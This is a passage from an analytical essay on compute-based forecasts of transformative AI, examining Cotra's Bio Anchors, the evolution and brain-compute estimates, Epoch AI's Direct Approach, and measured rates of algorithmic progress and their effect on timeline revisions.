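Part of her argument concerns the universal approximation theorem. Roughly stated, the theorem is that a large enough feedforward network (one that passes its input through a series of layers, without loops or memory) can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The theorem guarantees only that suitable parameters exist. Developers still need training to find them, so the theorem doesn't establish that they could build a network that can do anything a brain does.

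Lin uses the theory of feedforward networks in *Principles of Deep Learning Theory* to work out what training does in practice. On her reading, training such a network is roughly equivalent to fitting a linear model that can use any features of the input. This is a big improvement on older methods, which needed hand-designed features, but it is still a limited kind of computation that cannot, for example, use a memory. One commenter illustrates the limitation with addition, saying that a feedforward network trained only on sums below 100 will not learn to add 99 and 1, even though a network of that size could easily represent the correct procedure.

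The same commenter objected that Lin's technical section covers only feedforward networks, while recurrent networks and transformers behave very differently. He also asked why a model with access to every possible feature should count as limited. Lin agreed that she had not shown that other architectures can't scale. She had wanted to rebut the use of the theorem as evidence for deep learning, and to show how someone might prove a limit for another architecture if it had a similar theory. Another objection was that Cotra might never have relied on the theorem, but Lin cited the page where Cotra mentions it. Her review therefore removes one reason to believe the first premise but gives little evidence that it is false.

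Lin's other argument is about searching for architectures. Cotra can argue that if gradient descent on a known architecture fails, developers could search for a better one, as evolution did. Lin replies that they would first have to define which architectures to search. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, she thinks evolution searched a much larger space than the algorithms of 2020 cover, and that nobody knows how to describe it. Brains have complicated feedback connections, and their structure can change during an animal's life. If the search space leaves out the necessary design, no amount of compute will find it, and if the space is too large, the search may never finish. The commenter who asked about features thought Lin was asking for too much, because a useful AI system probably won't resemble a brain, and by the time anyone could specify it in detail, somebody would already be running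 it. That is a good reason not to wait for a specification before preparing for AI, but it doesn't establish that a search would succeed with any particular amount of compute.

Another commenter attributed the dispute to different intuitions about how likely the brain is to have a special architecture that lies outside current algorithms and that developers would not find even with 1e44 FLOP. Lin accepted this description. She puts the probability at about 50%, Cotra puts it at about 10%, and the commenter thought even 5% was generous. On Lin's view, the known route can therefore contribute at most 50% to the probability of transformative AI by any date. She expects this uncertainty to dominate the discussion of timelines and would like more work on estimating it.

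### Whether developers can afford it

For an upper limit, X should be an amount of compute that would very probably be enough, so the median requirement is too low. Moving from the long-horizon anchor's 1e38 FLOP to the evolution anchor's 1e41 raises Cotra's probability that the compute is enough from 80% to 90%. If compute grows fourfold a year, as in the earlier example, this delays the limit by only about five years. The delay is much longer under Cotra's own projections, in which compute grows more slowly and eventually reaches ceilings. Repeating evolution also takes more compute than any other route, and *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions whether the anchor's estimate is a true upper bound, since simulating the environment may require a large amount of additional compute.

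Karnofsky chose his dates with this kind of margin in mind. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where a single attempt takes an enormous amount of computation, which Karnofsky calls "swimming in compute". By 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals in history have performed. This makes affordability one of the easier premises to accept for late dates, but it doesn't show whether inputs other than compute will be available.

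### Data, environments and researchers

Developers who can pay for the computation also have to hire researchers and run experiments. Perhaps most importantly, Karnofsky notes, they have to set up the trial and error so that the model gets a huge number of attempts at the task that matters, which he says may be prohibitively difficult.

One forum reader replied that Karnofsky was greatly overstating the worry. The fullest debate about it was in the comments on his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, between Daniel Kokotajlo and greghb, a commenter who had worked on benchmarks for language models. greghb thinks a lack of data could hold AI back much more than a lack of compute. In his view, GPT-3's developers were lucky that a model can learn to predict the next word from ordinary text, which already exists in vast quantities. If models can't learn enough from ordinary text, nobody knows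 what to use instead. A collection of text may contain physics textbooks with exercises and, much later, the answers, so a model could improve its predictions by learning to solve the exercises. But nobody had a good way to tell whether models were learning physics, or whether the text contained enough physics for them to learn it.

Kokotajlo replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on compute for one training run could spend $1 billion on 2,000 trained professionals, each paid $100,000 a year for five years, to build training environments and collect data. It would not have to do this for every task, because one transformative task would be enough.

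A budget of that size can pay for environments more easily than for examples. Those 2,000 people would work about 20 million hours. If each data point took nine hours of human work, the midpoint of Cotra's medium horizon, they would produce roughly two million data points. With her central values, a model with 3e14 parameters needs about 6.5e14 data points. So the staff would instead have to build software that sets tasks and scores the results automatically, which is much easier for programming than for running a company.

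Kokotajlo also argued that people become generally intelligent without much data, so an AI might too. greghb answered that a newborn's brain is already the product of long evolution, and that a transformer can't learn nearly as much from a lifetime of experience. greghb's answer is the relevant one for the upper limit, because an AI that learned as efficiently as a child would be an alternative to the known route that needs less compute. That possibility raises the forecast probability of transformative AI, but it doesn't help developers following the known route.

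Lastly, Kokotajlo argues that Cotra's model already covers the problem. He reads about half of her 10% residual as the chance that data and environments are a very strong bottleneck, and suggests that anyone who thinks the chance is higher can raise the figure. But Cotra's residual is based on the assumption that the data is available, so this doubt belongs under the third premise. A lack of data could delay K even if the compute estimate is exactly right.

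Karnofsky agreed with greghb on most of these points. He called the worry one of the most compelling objections to Bio Anchors and thought it stronger than the points Yudkowsky focuses on. He was also unconvinced that one transformative task would be enough. If automating any one of many independent tasks would transform the world, he would expect transformative events to have been more common in history.

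He still accepted Cotra's rough dates. If compute became plentiful and data scarce, he would expect companies to concentrate on data, and they would have decades to do it. They could record researchers and contractors at work, or design products that collect data as people use them. Automating science and engineering, where people already do much of their work on computers, might be enough for transformative AI. AIs could also compete with one another in a simulated world, since he thinks the human environment was challenging mostly because of other people.

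Cotra describes how a product could supply its own training data. A company could train a language model on general text, then on transcripts of customer-service calls, and then let it handle real calls while a person stands by to take over. The company would then train the model further on ratings from customers and supervisors. Cotra thinks models trained on such short tasks could automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of economically valuable work. The method is harder to extend to a year-long research project, because calls last only a few minutes and customers can judge them at once.

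Long projects also take time that money can't always shorten. Cotra notes that a model with a long horizon would have to run much faster than a person, or training would take too long. Suppose the model runs a thousand times faster, so that a year of its experience takes about nine hours, and training needs 10,000 updates one after another. Training would still take ten years. If the feedback comes from something like a clinical trial, a faster model doesn't help, because the trial takes just as long.

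Karnofsky's appeal to incentives shows that many people would work on these problems, but not that they would succeed by a particular year. It is most persuasive for dates several decades away. He acknowledges that 15 years might not be enough to assemble the right data and environments, even with plenty of compute.

### Whether anyone would take the route

Cotra's ceiling on spending for one training run would have been about $200 billion in 2020. A company or government would have to risk that much on a method that had never produced a transformative model, and it might doubt the method even if the method would work.

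A delay of this kind postpones the limit but doesn't remove it, because the cost of training keeps falling. Under Cotra's assumptions about prices and algorithms, the cost halves about every 15 months. After ten years, the $200 billion run would cost less than $1 billion, and many more organisations could attempt it. Laws could cause a longer delay if the main governments agreed to enforce them, because a banned training run would remain illegal even as its cost fell.

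Somebody may also have found a method that needs less compute by then, and plentiful compute would help them find it. Ahuja and Schmidt report an argument by Carl Shulman and another commenter that researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of compute fairly soon after they have it. If this is right, the growth of compute makes transformative AI more likely even if the first premise is false. But a forecaster could no longer get a date from the compute estimate, because X would be the amount of compute required by a method that doesn't work.

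### Why the limit says little against early dates

The remaining upper limit depends on the priced version of the scaling hypothesis. It applies to K, which may be later than the year when compute becomes affordable. The limit is firmer for 2100 than for 2060 because every premise has more time to come true. It gives almost no support to the claim that transformative AI will not arrive soon.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the known method has only a 5% chance of being feasible by 2030. If some other method has a 1% chance of succeeding by then in the remaining cases, the total chance of transformative AI by 2030 is about 6%. If that 1% is instead 50%, the total is about 53%, even though the compute estimate for the known method is the same. To argue that 2030 is too early, the forecaster would need evidence that no method requiring less compute is achievable by then.

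Even for the known route, compute estimates leave the probability of an early date very uncertain. Cotra published a conservative and an aggressive version of her forecast alongside her best guess. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists their probabilities for transformative AI by 2036 as 2% for the conservative version, 45% for the aggressive one and 18% for the best guess. Karnofsky thinks Bio Anchors somewhat understates the case for 2036, because profitable AI products could attract investment that improves algorithms and hardware faster than expected, which would lead to more profitable products. He is reluctant to go above 50% because every story he has heard for such an early date needs several uncertain things to go right.

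Bio Anchors weakens some arguments for early dates, such as Kurzweil's, which left out the cost of training. Karnofsky says Cotra's work lengthened his own timelines for this kind of reason. His case against people who expect AI soon on other grounds rests mostly on the lack of strong positive arguments for their view and on the burden of proof. One commenter on his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* pointed out that the burden may be reversed when people decide what to do, because someone who prepares too early usually loses less than someone who prepares too late. Karnofsky agreed and said he often acts as though transformative AI were 10 to 15 years away, although his median estimate was about 40.

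## Compute estimates that assume less about deep learning

The upper-limit argument requires a known method that would work, and for Cotra's neural network anchors, the evidence for that comes from deep learning. A forecaster who distrusts this evidence can instead estimate how much compute would be enough from the computation a human brain performs or from the history of animal evolution. Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" avoids comparisons with biology, but it relies on scaling laws even more heavily than Cotra does.

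### The running cost of a brain

Cotra's formula starts from Carlsmith's figure of 1e15 FLOP per second for the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, summarises the investigation behind it, for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He wanted to know how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as the brain does. His full report for Open Philanthropy takes for granted that a powerful enough computer could do this in principle. It assumes nothing about neural networks or how anyone would train them. He uses four methods:

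- **The mechanistic method** adds up the cost of simulating the brain's workings in as much detail as its performance requires. Carlsmith estimates that 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP per second would cover learning and the ordinary signals between neurons, and he argues that the brain's other signalling processes would add little.
- **The functional method** takes a part of the brain whose job an artificial system can already do, such as the retina, and scales up that system's cost to the whole brain.
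- **The limit method** uses the brain's energy supply. By Landauer's principle, a law of physics, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3e-21 joules at body temperature. A 20-watt brain can therefore erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, 7e21 FLOP per second is enough.
- **The communication method** infers the brain's computing capacity from how much information its cells send one another.

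In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith judges it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain. He gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 1e21. Both judgements assume that somebody has the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

Because of that condition, his estimate gives no date. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) put the fastest supercomputer of the time at 1e16 FLOP per second. That was ten times Carlsmith's central figure, but nobody had a program that would have made the machine as capable as a person.

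The estimate affects a forecast only when combined with assumptions about training, which magnify its errors. In Cotra's formula, a model that performs ten times as much computation per second takes about 63 times as much compute to train, because it also needs more data. Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17, which spans four orders of magnitude, therefore leads to a range of about seven orders of magnitude in training compute.

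### How much computation evolution used

Cotra's evolution anchor includes the cost of the search. Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation that all nervous systems performed per second. Animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 1e16 seconds. For the second quantity, she uses nematodes, tiny worms of which between 1e20 and 1e22 are alive today. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she allows each worm 1e4 FLOP per second. The calculation is then:

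1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP per second = 1e25 FLOP per second

1e25 FLOP per second × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

This treats the average ancestor as about as simple as a nematode and assumes that about 1e21 such animals were alive at any time. Today's seven billion people add about 7e24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as all the nematodes, but there were far fewer people for almost all of that period. (The figure of 3e24 that Cotra uses when she compares evolution with AlphaStar also gives about 1e41 if one counts a full billion years.)

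The evolution-based estimate doesn't depend on gradient descent. If natural selection, which searches blindly, produced human intelligence using nervous activity equivalent to 1e41 FLOP, a similar search on a computer should be able to produce it with a similar amount of compute, even if deep learning levels off. The argument still assumes that a computer can imitate nervous activity with the estimated compute, that the rest of the simulation takes little compute, and that human intelligence didn't evolve through extraordinary luck.

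### Why people might do better than evolution

Cotra expects engineers to need much less than 1e41 FLOP, partly because they could use smaller populations and clearer tests of ability. Shulman and Bostrom add that evolution did not select specifically for intelligence. A better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of natural selection acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites, or removes lethal mutations that keep recurring. Engineers could avoid this waste and use intelligence tests that get gradually harder. Shulman and Bostrom cannot tell whether this would reduce the compute needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

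Cotra nevertheless leaves her median at 1e41. She thinks she may have underestimated evolution's computation because she ignored the precursors of neurons, or because simulating the DNA of very simple animals might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Some machine learning researchers would also argue for a larger total. She allows for these possibilities by leaving out the expected reduction in computation, which she admits is an easy way to do it.

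### Doubts about the numbers

The range for nematodes alone puts the total between 1e40 and 1e42 FLOP. An earlier estimate by Shulman and Bostrom assumed 1e19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, then multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gives 1e25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, a realistic one about 1.2 million, and a highly detailed one up to ten thousand times more. Models that represent whole groups of neurons could need a thousand times less compute than the simple one.

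They conclude that repeating a billion years of evolution within one year would take a computer capable of 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP per second, but the low end of their stated inputs gives 1e34, not 1e31. Over a year, 1e34 FLOP per second comes to about 3e41 FLOP, close to Cotra's total, while the high end comes to about 3e51. Cotra's assumptions amount to roughly 30 FLOP per second for each nematode neuron, which is why her total is near the bottom of this range. Her figure is therefore an upper limit only if a neuron can be imitated well enough with that little compute.

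### The cost of the environment

Animals evolved in a physical world that already existed, but a computer rerun of evolution would have to simulate one. Ahuja and Schmidt list estimates of the computation this would add, which differ enormously. One is between 5e27 and at least 4e29 FLOP, which is negligible compared with 1e41 FLOP. Another is 1e60 FLOP, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

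They also discuss an estimate by Ege Erdil, which converts the energy Earth receives from the Sun into computation at the Landauer minimum and gives 1e45 FLOP. Using the efficiency of the human body instead, they get 2e40 FLOP, which they propose as a better upper limit than Cotra's. These figures are hard to reproduce. About 1.7e17 joules of sunlight reach Earth each second, or 1.7e33 joules in 1e16 seconds. At the Landauer minimum, that could erase more than 1e53 bits. Even at the brain's efficiency, taken as 1e15 FLOP per second on 20 watts, the same energy would supply about 1e47 FLOP. Both estimates therefore seem to count only a small fraction of the sunlight, and 2e40 is not a safe upper limit.

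The best reply is that nobody would need to simulate the Earth. Cotra notes that text, code and images take almost no computation to supply to a model, and that running a video game took about as much computation as running the programs that played it. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than an imitation of nature. They reject giving simulated creatures robot bodies in the real world because important evolutionary steps might then take millions of years.

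This reply is plausible, but it weakens the reason for using evolution as a guide, which is that only the original environment is known to have produced intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to find the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve and gave up. They point out that an estimate based on such a world would rest on speculation about what might be enough rather than on what happened in evolution.

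### Whether evolution was lucky

Any species that asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve will find that it evolved on its own planet. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would be true whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. If it rarely evolves, a simulation of a single Earth would almost certainly fail to produce it. If it evolves on one planet in a million, for example, developers should expect to simulate about a million Earths, which would take 1e47 FLOP by Cotra's estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil also allows up to six orders of magnitude for this selection effect.

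How seriously to take the problem depends on a dispute in anthropics, the study of how to reason from one's own existence as an observer. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin toss that creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. One of these people learns they are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from all observers of some kind. After heads, everybody is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only 1% are, so someone who learns they are in one of those rooms should consider heads a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before anyone checks a room number. The two effects cancel, so the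 person in the first ten rooms should consider heads and tails equally likely.

The self-indication assumption strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because far more observers would then exist. That would support the estimate based on evolution, but the assumption has other consequences that are hard to accept. Somebody who accepts it should believe that intelligence evolves easily even if the biological evidence made the opposite a trillion trillion times as probable. They should also be certain that there are infinitely many observers like them if they initially gave this any chance. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that people evolved is no evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

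Other facts are still evidence of how easily traits evolve. Observers could exist without echolocation, so finding it on Earth suggests that it evolves easily. Similarly, the fact that only intelligent beings can ask about intelligence can't explain why it also evolved outside the human line. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants are also very intelligent, and their lineages separated from the human line long ago.

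These cases rule out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. Nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, evolved only once. No other species shows that the last step to human ability is easy, and an octopus's brain may work in a way that would never scale up to that level. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence is consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but should still make people more confident that AI is feasible.

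A forecaster could also cite neural networks that already recognise objects and use language as evidence that these abilities are not so hard to find. That seems a better reply than citing octopuses for the final step to human ability, but it makes the estimate depend on deep learning again.

### From prediction error to indistinguishable text

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) ask how much compute it would take to train a model whose writing an expert could not tell from a person's. Their method, the Direct Approach, doesn't rely on comparisons with brains or evolution. They reason that a judge could use any serious weakness in the model to tell the two apart, so a model that passes should be at least as competent as the people it imitates. But a model can be competent without imitating people well. A program can, for example, play Go superbly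 in a style nobody would mistake for a human's. They therefore treat the compute needed for imitation as an upper limit on the compute needed for competence.

They start from the Chinchilla scaling law:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, the part that remains however large N and D become, because even a perfect predictor can't know which word a writer will choose next. The other two terms are the reducible error. A sequence of steps turns this error into a length of text:

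1. An ideal judge knows how likely each token is in human writing and how likely it is in the model's writing. The ratio of these probabilities is evidence about who wrote the text.
2. The average natural logarithm of this ratio, per token of human text, is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If E is the true uncertainty of human text, the divergence equals the reducible error.
3. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% confident needs odds of 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. One time in ten, the judge ends up equally confident of the wrong answer. The average evidence needed is therefore 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2, or about 1.76.
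4. The ideal judge needs about 1.76 ÷ reducible error tokens to decide.
5. Human judges miss much of the evidence. The number of tokens is therefore multiplied by a slowdown factor, which Barnett and Besiroglu assume is constant.

They call the resulting length the model's k-performance. If an expert needed 250 moves to tell a chess program from a grandmaster, the program would probably play about as well as a grandmaster, because most games end in fewer moves.

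### An example: a scientific paper

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* bases its estimate on scientific papers, since AI that could do scientific research would probably be transformative. An average paper has about 4,200 words, or 5,600 tokens. The model's median slowdown factor is 53.1, so an ideal judge should need about 105 tokens (5,600 ÷ 53.1). The reducible error can then be at most about 0.017 (1.76 ÷ 105).

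Epoch AI's central values for the scaling law are A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, the cheapest way to reach the target is a model with about 3.6e13 parameters trained on 4.1e16 tokens. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token:

6 × 3.6e13 × 4.1e16 ≈ 9e30 FLOP

The result is about 1e31, which happens to match Cotra's short-horizon median. (The Chinchilla paper itself gives A as about 406, which would roughly double the answer.)

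The apparent precision is misleading, because making the reducible error ten times smaller takes about three million times as much compute. Epoch AI puts the 15th and 85th percentiles of the slowdown factor at about 10 and 290. The same paper-length text would require 5e35 FLOP with the lower factor and 1e26 FLOP with the higher one. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the necessary length runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. Even with the slowdown fixed at 53.1, that range moves the requirement from about 1e28 to 2e41 FLOP.

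Experiments could narrow this range. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to say, quickly and with well-calibrated confidence, whether a person wrote it. Comparing their speed with an ideal judge's would give the slowdown factor. They also suggest applying the method to noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and comparing the predicted compute with what developers needed.

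### What the Direct Approach assumes

The scaling law has to hold far beyond the training runs used to derive it. Training Chinchilla took about 6e23 FLOP, so the example extends the curve by seven orders of magnitude. The example also needs more than 100,000 times the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al.) starts from the problem that compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text.

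More compute alone can't make up for the missing text. With 3e14 tokens, a thousand times GPT-3's supply, the data term in the formula would be about 0.036. That is twice the total error allowed in the example, so a model of any size would miss the target. Kim and colleagues find that better training recipes get more out of limited data, but even with their improved recipe, the loss approaches a floor as the model grows.

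A less obvious assumption is that E includes no errors specific to the kind of model used to estimate it. Researchers estimate E by fitting a curve to one kind of model and one collection of text, so it may include errors that this kind of model can never eliminate. The original estimate of E is 1.69, and the example allows an error of only 1% of that. If as little as 1% of E were a permanent weakness of the model, a judge could always tell its papers from real ones before reaching the end. In terms of the scaling hypothesis, the model would have levelled off, and the fitted curve would not show it.

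Even a successful imitation might not be transformative. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett concedes that research also involves devising experiments and collecting data. He argues that a system whose papers experts judge to be good must be carrying out those steps reliably. This is persuasive if the judges can check the results, but a model trained only on text could learn to report plausible experiments that nobody performed. One commenter also worried that a model's average loss could keep falling as it learned more about non-scientific web pages, without any gain in scientific ability.

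Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use a simple power law to predict scores on several popular benchmarks directly from the training budget, without interpreting the loss. This connects compute to something people can observe, but a forecaster would still have to say what score would indicate AI capable of transforming the economy.

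### How its authors regard the result

When Barnett introduced the method, he wrote that it would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI, although he thought existing models were probably even worse. His central estimate was 1e30 to 1e35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 1e40 a reasonable hard upper limit. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, describes the method's output as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling laws continuing to hold.

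In July 2023, Epoch AI changed its interactive model because the method gives an upper limit on the compute required, not a best guess. The model now takes the number of orders of magnitude between each requirement and 1e25 FLOP and multiplies it by five sevenths, so a requirement of 1e31 FLOP becomes about 2e29. Epoch AI thinks the upper limit is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high if deep learning remains dominant, but the size of the correction is a matter of judgement.

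With this change and later revisions to the growth rates, the model gives transformative AI a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI warns that these figures are not its authors' overall views. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, which draws on a wider range of evidence, argues for a chance of only 47% before 2043.

### Whether weaker assumptions give looser limits

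| Estimate | Main assumption | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's brain estimate | A computer can do what a brain does. | About 1e15 FLOP per second to run the right software, with no training cost or date | Nobody may know how to write or train the software. |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | A blind search would succeed again with as much computation as all nervous systems have performed. | About 1e41 FLOP | Evolution may have been lucky, and its environment may be expensive to simulate. |
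| Direct Approach | The scaling law continues, and text that passes for an expert's shows an expert's ability. | About 1e31 FLOP for text as long as a scientific paper | A tenfold change in the length or the slowdown factor changes the answer about three-million-fold. |

The Direct Approach's stronger assumptions about deep learning lower the central estimate but don't give a firmer limit, at least until somebody measures the slowdown factor and finds out what length of text matters. Of the estimates that assume less, the brain estimate puts no limit on the date, and the evolution anchor is ten orders of magnitude above the Direct Approach's central result for a scientific paper. But uncertainty about the length of text is enough to take the Direct Approach past 1e41.

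The evolution anchor also makes strong assumptions about the size of ancient animal populations, how little compute it takes to simulate their neurons, and how much luck evolution needed to produce intelligence. These assumptions are useful to a sceptic mainly because they can be true even if the performance of neural networks levels off. Somebody who accepts them but rejects all of Cotra's claims about deep learning still gets an upper limit, though on her projections it falls only around 2100. If it took a million Earths to produce one intelligent species, that limit would no longer hold.

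## How changes in efficiency and new methods affect the estimate

Forecasters who base their estimates on compute expect efficiency to improve, and they assume they can predict how fast. They measure this improvement on the same scale as bigger training runs by using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. People sometimes say that these forecasts assume known methods would work with enough compute at roughly current efficiency, but the part about efficiency is wrong.

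Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains software progress with a curve of capability against training compute. A software innovation shifts the curve to the left by some factor, because the same capability takes less compute. A forecaster who uses this factor as a multiplier assumes that the shift is about the same size all along the curve. The forecaster also has to predict how the factor grows from year to year, and the Bio Anchors prediction of that growth was badly wrong.

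### The rate Cotra assumed

Cotra wrote that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 study of image-recognition programs by Hernandez and Brown. Hernandez and Brown trained six published designs from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, and the compute required halved about every 16 months across the six designs.

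She then slowed this rate, for reasons Astral Codex Ten quotes. Image recognition is a narrow task with a clear score, so many researchers could work directly on improving that score. Researchers can't do this for a transformative model because they don't have one to measure. Improvements would have to carry over from other tasks, and halving the total compute needed might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. According to a colleague's summary, an older study of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She settled on three years for the genome anchor. Among the others, she chose two years for the three that need the most compute, three years for the short-horizon anchor and 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor.

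Epoch AI's later measurements put the efficiency gain at about a factor of three per year, which compounds to about 59,000 over ten years. Cotra's rate of about 1.3 compounds to about 14, and Hernandez and Brown's rate of 1.7 to about 220. Only about a third of Cotra's error (on a logarithmic scale) came from assuming slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, and the rest came from their study of image classifiers. Astral Codex Ten attributes the study's low rate to the choice of task, because matching AlexNet had become easy and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute, whereas methods at the frontier had much more room to improve.

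Her model also limits total algorithmic improvement to two orders of magnitude for the short-horizon anchor, three for the medium-horizon anchor and five for the evolution anchor. At the pace she assumed, the first two limits were about 20 years away. If algorithms improved by a factor of three per year, they would gain two orders of magnitude in a little over four years, so anyone who corrected the rate in her model would also have to reconsider the limits.

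### Davidson's model and Crox's update

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extends Bio Anchors to cover the period in which AI begins to speed up its own development. According to his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the report builds on the three-factor core of Bio Anchors. It also uses the same kind of estimate for the compute needed to train the most capable system, which it defines as one that can do every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

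Davidson's main addition is that automation happens gradually. Less capable systems can already do some tasks, which the model weights by their economic value in 2020. His best guess is that a system able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them. As developers cross that gap, AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms, and its success attracts more investment. Both make effective compute grow faster, which automates further tasks. In Bio Anchors, by contrast, the growth rates don't depend on how capable AI has become.

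The model originally forecast full automation of the economy in about 2040. John Crox updated it with Epoch AI's measurements in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), and Scott Alexander relied on this update in his February 2026 retrospective on Bio Anchors for Astral Codex Ten. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to improve by a factor of 3.6 a year when the true figure was 10.7, and that the corrected model gives 2030.

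The 3.6 appears to be a slip. Earlier in the same article, Alexander gives 3.6 as Epoch AI's figure for growth in physical compute alone, and multiplying it by the threefold gain from algorithms gives roughly 10.7. Crox puts growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5 a year. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 come to almost the same, since her rates for prices, spending and algorithms multiply to between 2.4 and 2.6. For a gap of ten orders of magnitude, the difference is considerable:

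| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the figure comes from | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Davidson's original model, according to Crox | 25.1 |
| 3.6 times | Alexander's figure for the forecasts | 18.0 |
| 10.7 times | Alexander's figure for what happened | 9.7 |
| 12 times | Crox's figure for what happened | 9.3 |

With Alexander's numbers the error costs about eight years, and with Crox's about sixteen.

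The forecasters also underestimated growth in physical compute. If they expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and algorithmic efficiency by 1.3, then they expected physical compute to grow by about 1.9, and it grew by 3.6. Correcting only the algorithmic growth rate shortens the 25 years to about 13, and correcting only the physical one shortens them to about 15. Alexander thinks the forecasters were close on spending and prices, but they also ignored that developers were running training for longer, and small errors in the same direction multiply.

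The date of 2030 depends on a second change too, which Alexander's account leaves out. Crox also lowered the amount of compute that full automation requires, from 1e36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms to 2e32. He gives the effect of each change separately:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

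His headline date of 2030 averages three scenarios, dated 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, two of which assume that growth will slow. So measured growth rates account for less than half of the revision, at least if one makes each change separately.

Crox got the lower requirement by assuming that the best systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He estimated that they had used about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute and followed Davidson's curve from there to 100%. He says the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence, and he had to guess the size of some systems from what their developers charged for them. In his conservative scenario, the 2024 systems could do only 1% of the tasks, and going from 1% to 100% takes eight orders of magnitude more effective compute instead of six, which raises the requirement to 1e35.

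This change matters for the scaling hypothesis because Cotra's requirement is based on brains, while Crox's comes mostly from extending a curve that starts at what language models could do in 2024. Someone who suspects that the last tasks need something other than more compute has reason to doubt the 2e32 figure but not the growth rate, and so could accept the revision to 2034 while rejecting the one to 2030.

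### How fast algorithms have improved

The threefold yearly gain is uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the published results of more than 200 language models and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, a roughly 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. But the models they compared differ in many ways at once, and developers with more compute may also be better at using it. A later correction for that bias reduced the total gain by about a factor of ten.

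Experiments avoid the problem, because researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two. If the separate gains multiplied, a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that transformers replaced. In a direct comparison, it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Improvements overlap, so multiplying the gains reported for many advances can exaggerate their combined effect.

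Even with better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) included, the total efficiency gain came to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold. At the smallest scales, algorithms may have improved less than hardware did over the same decade.

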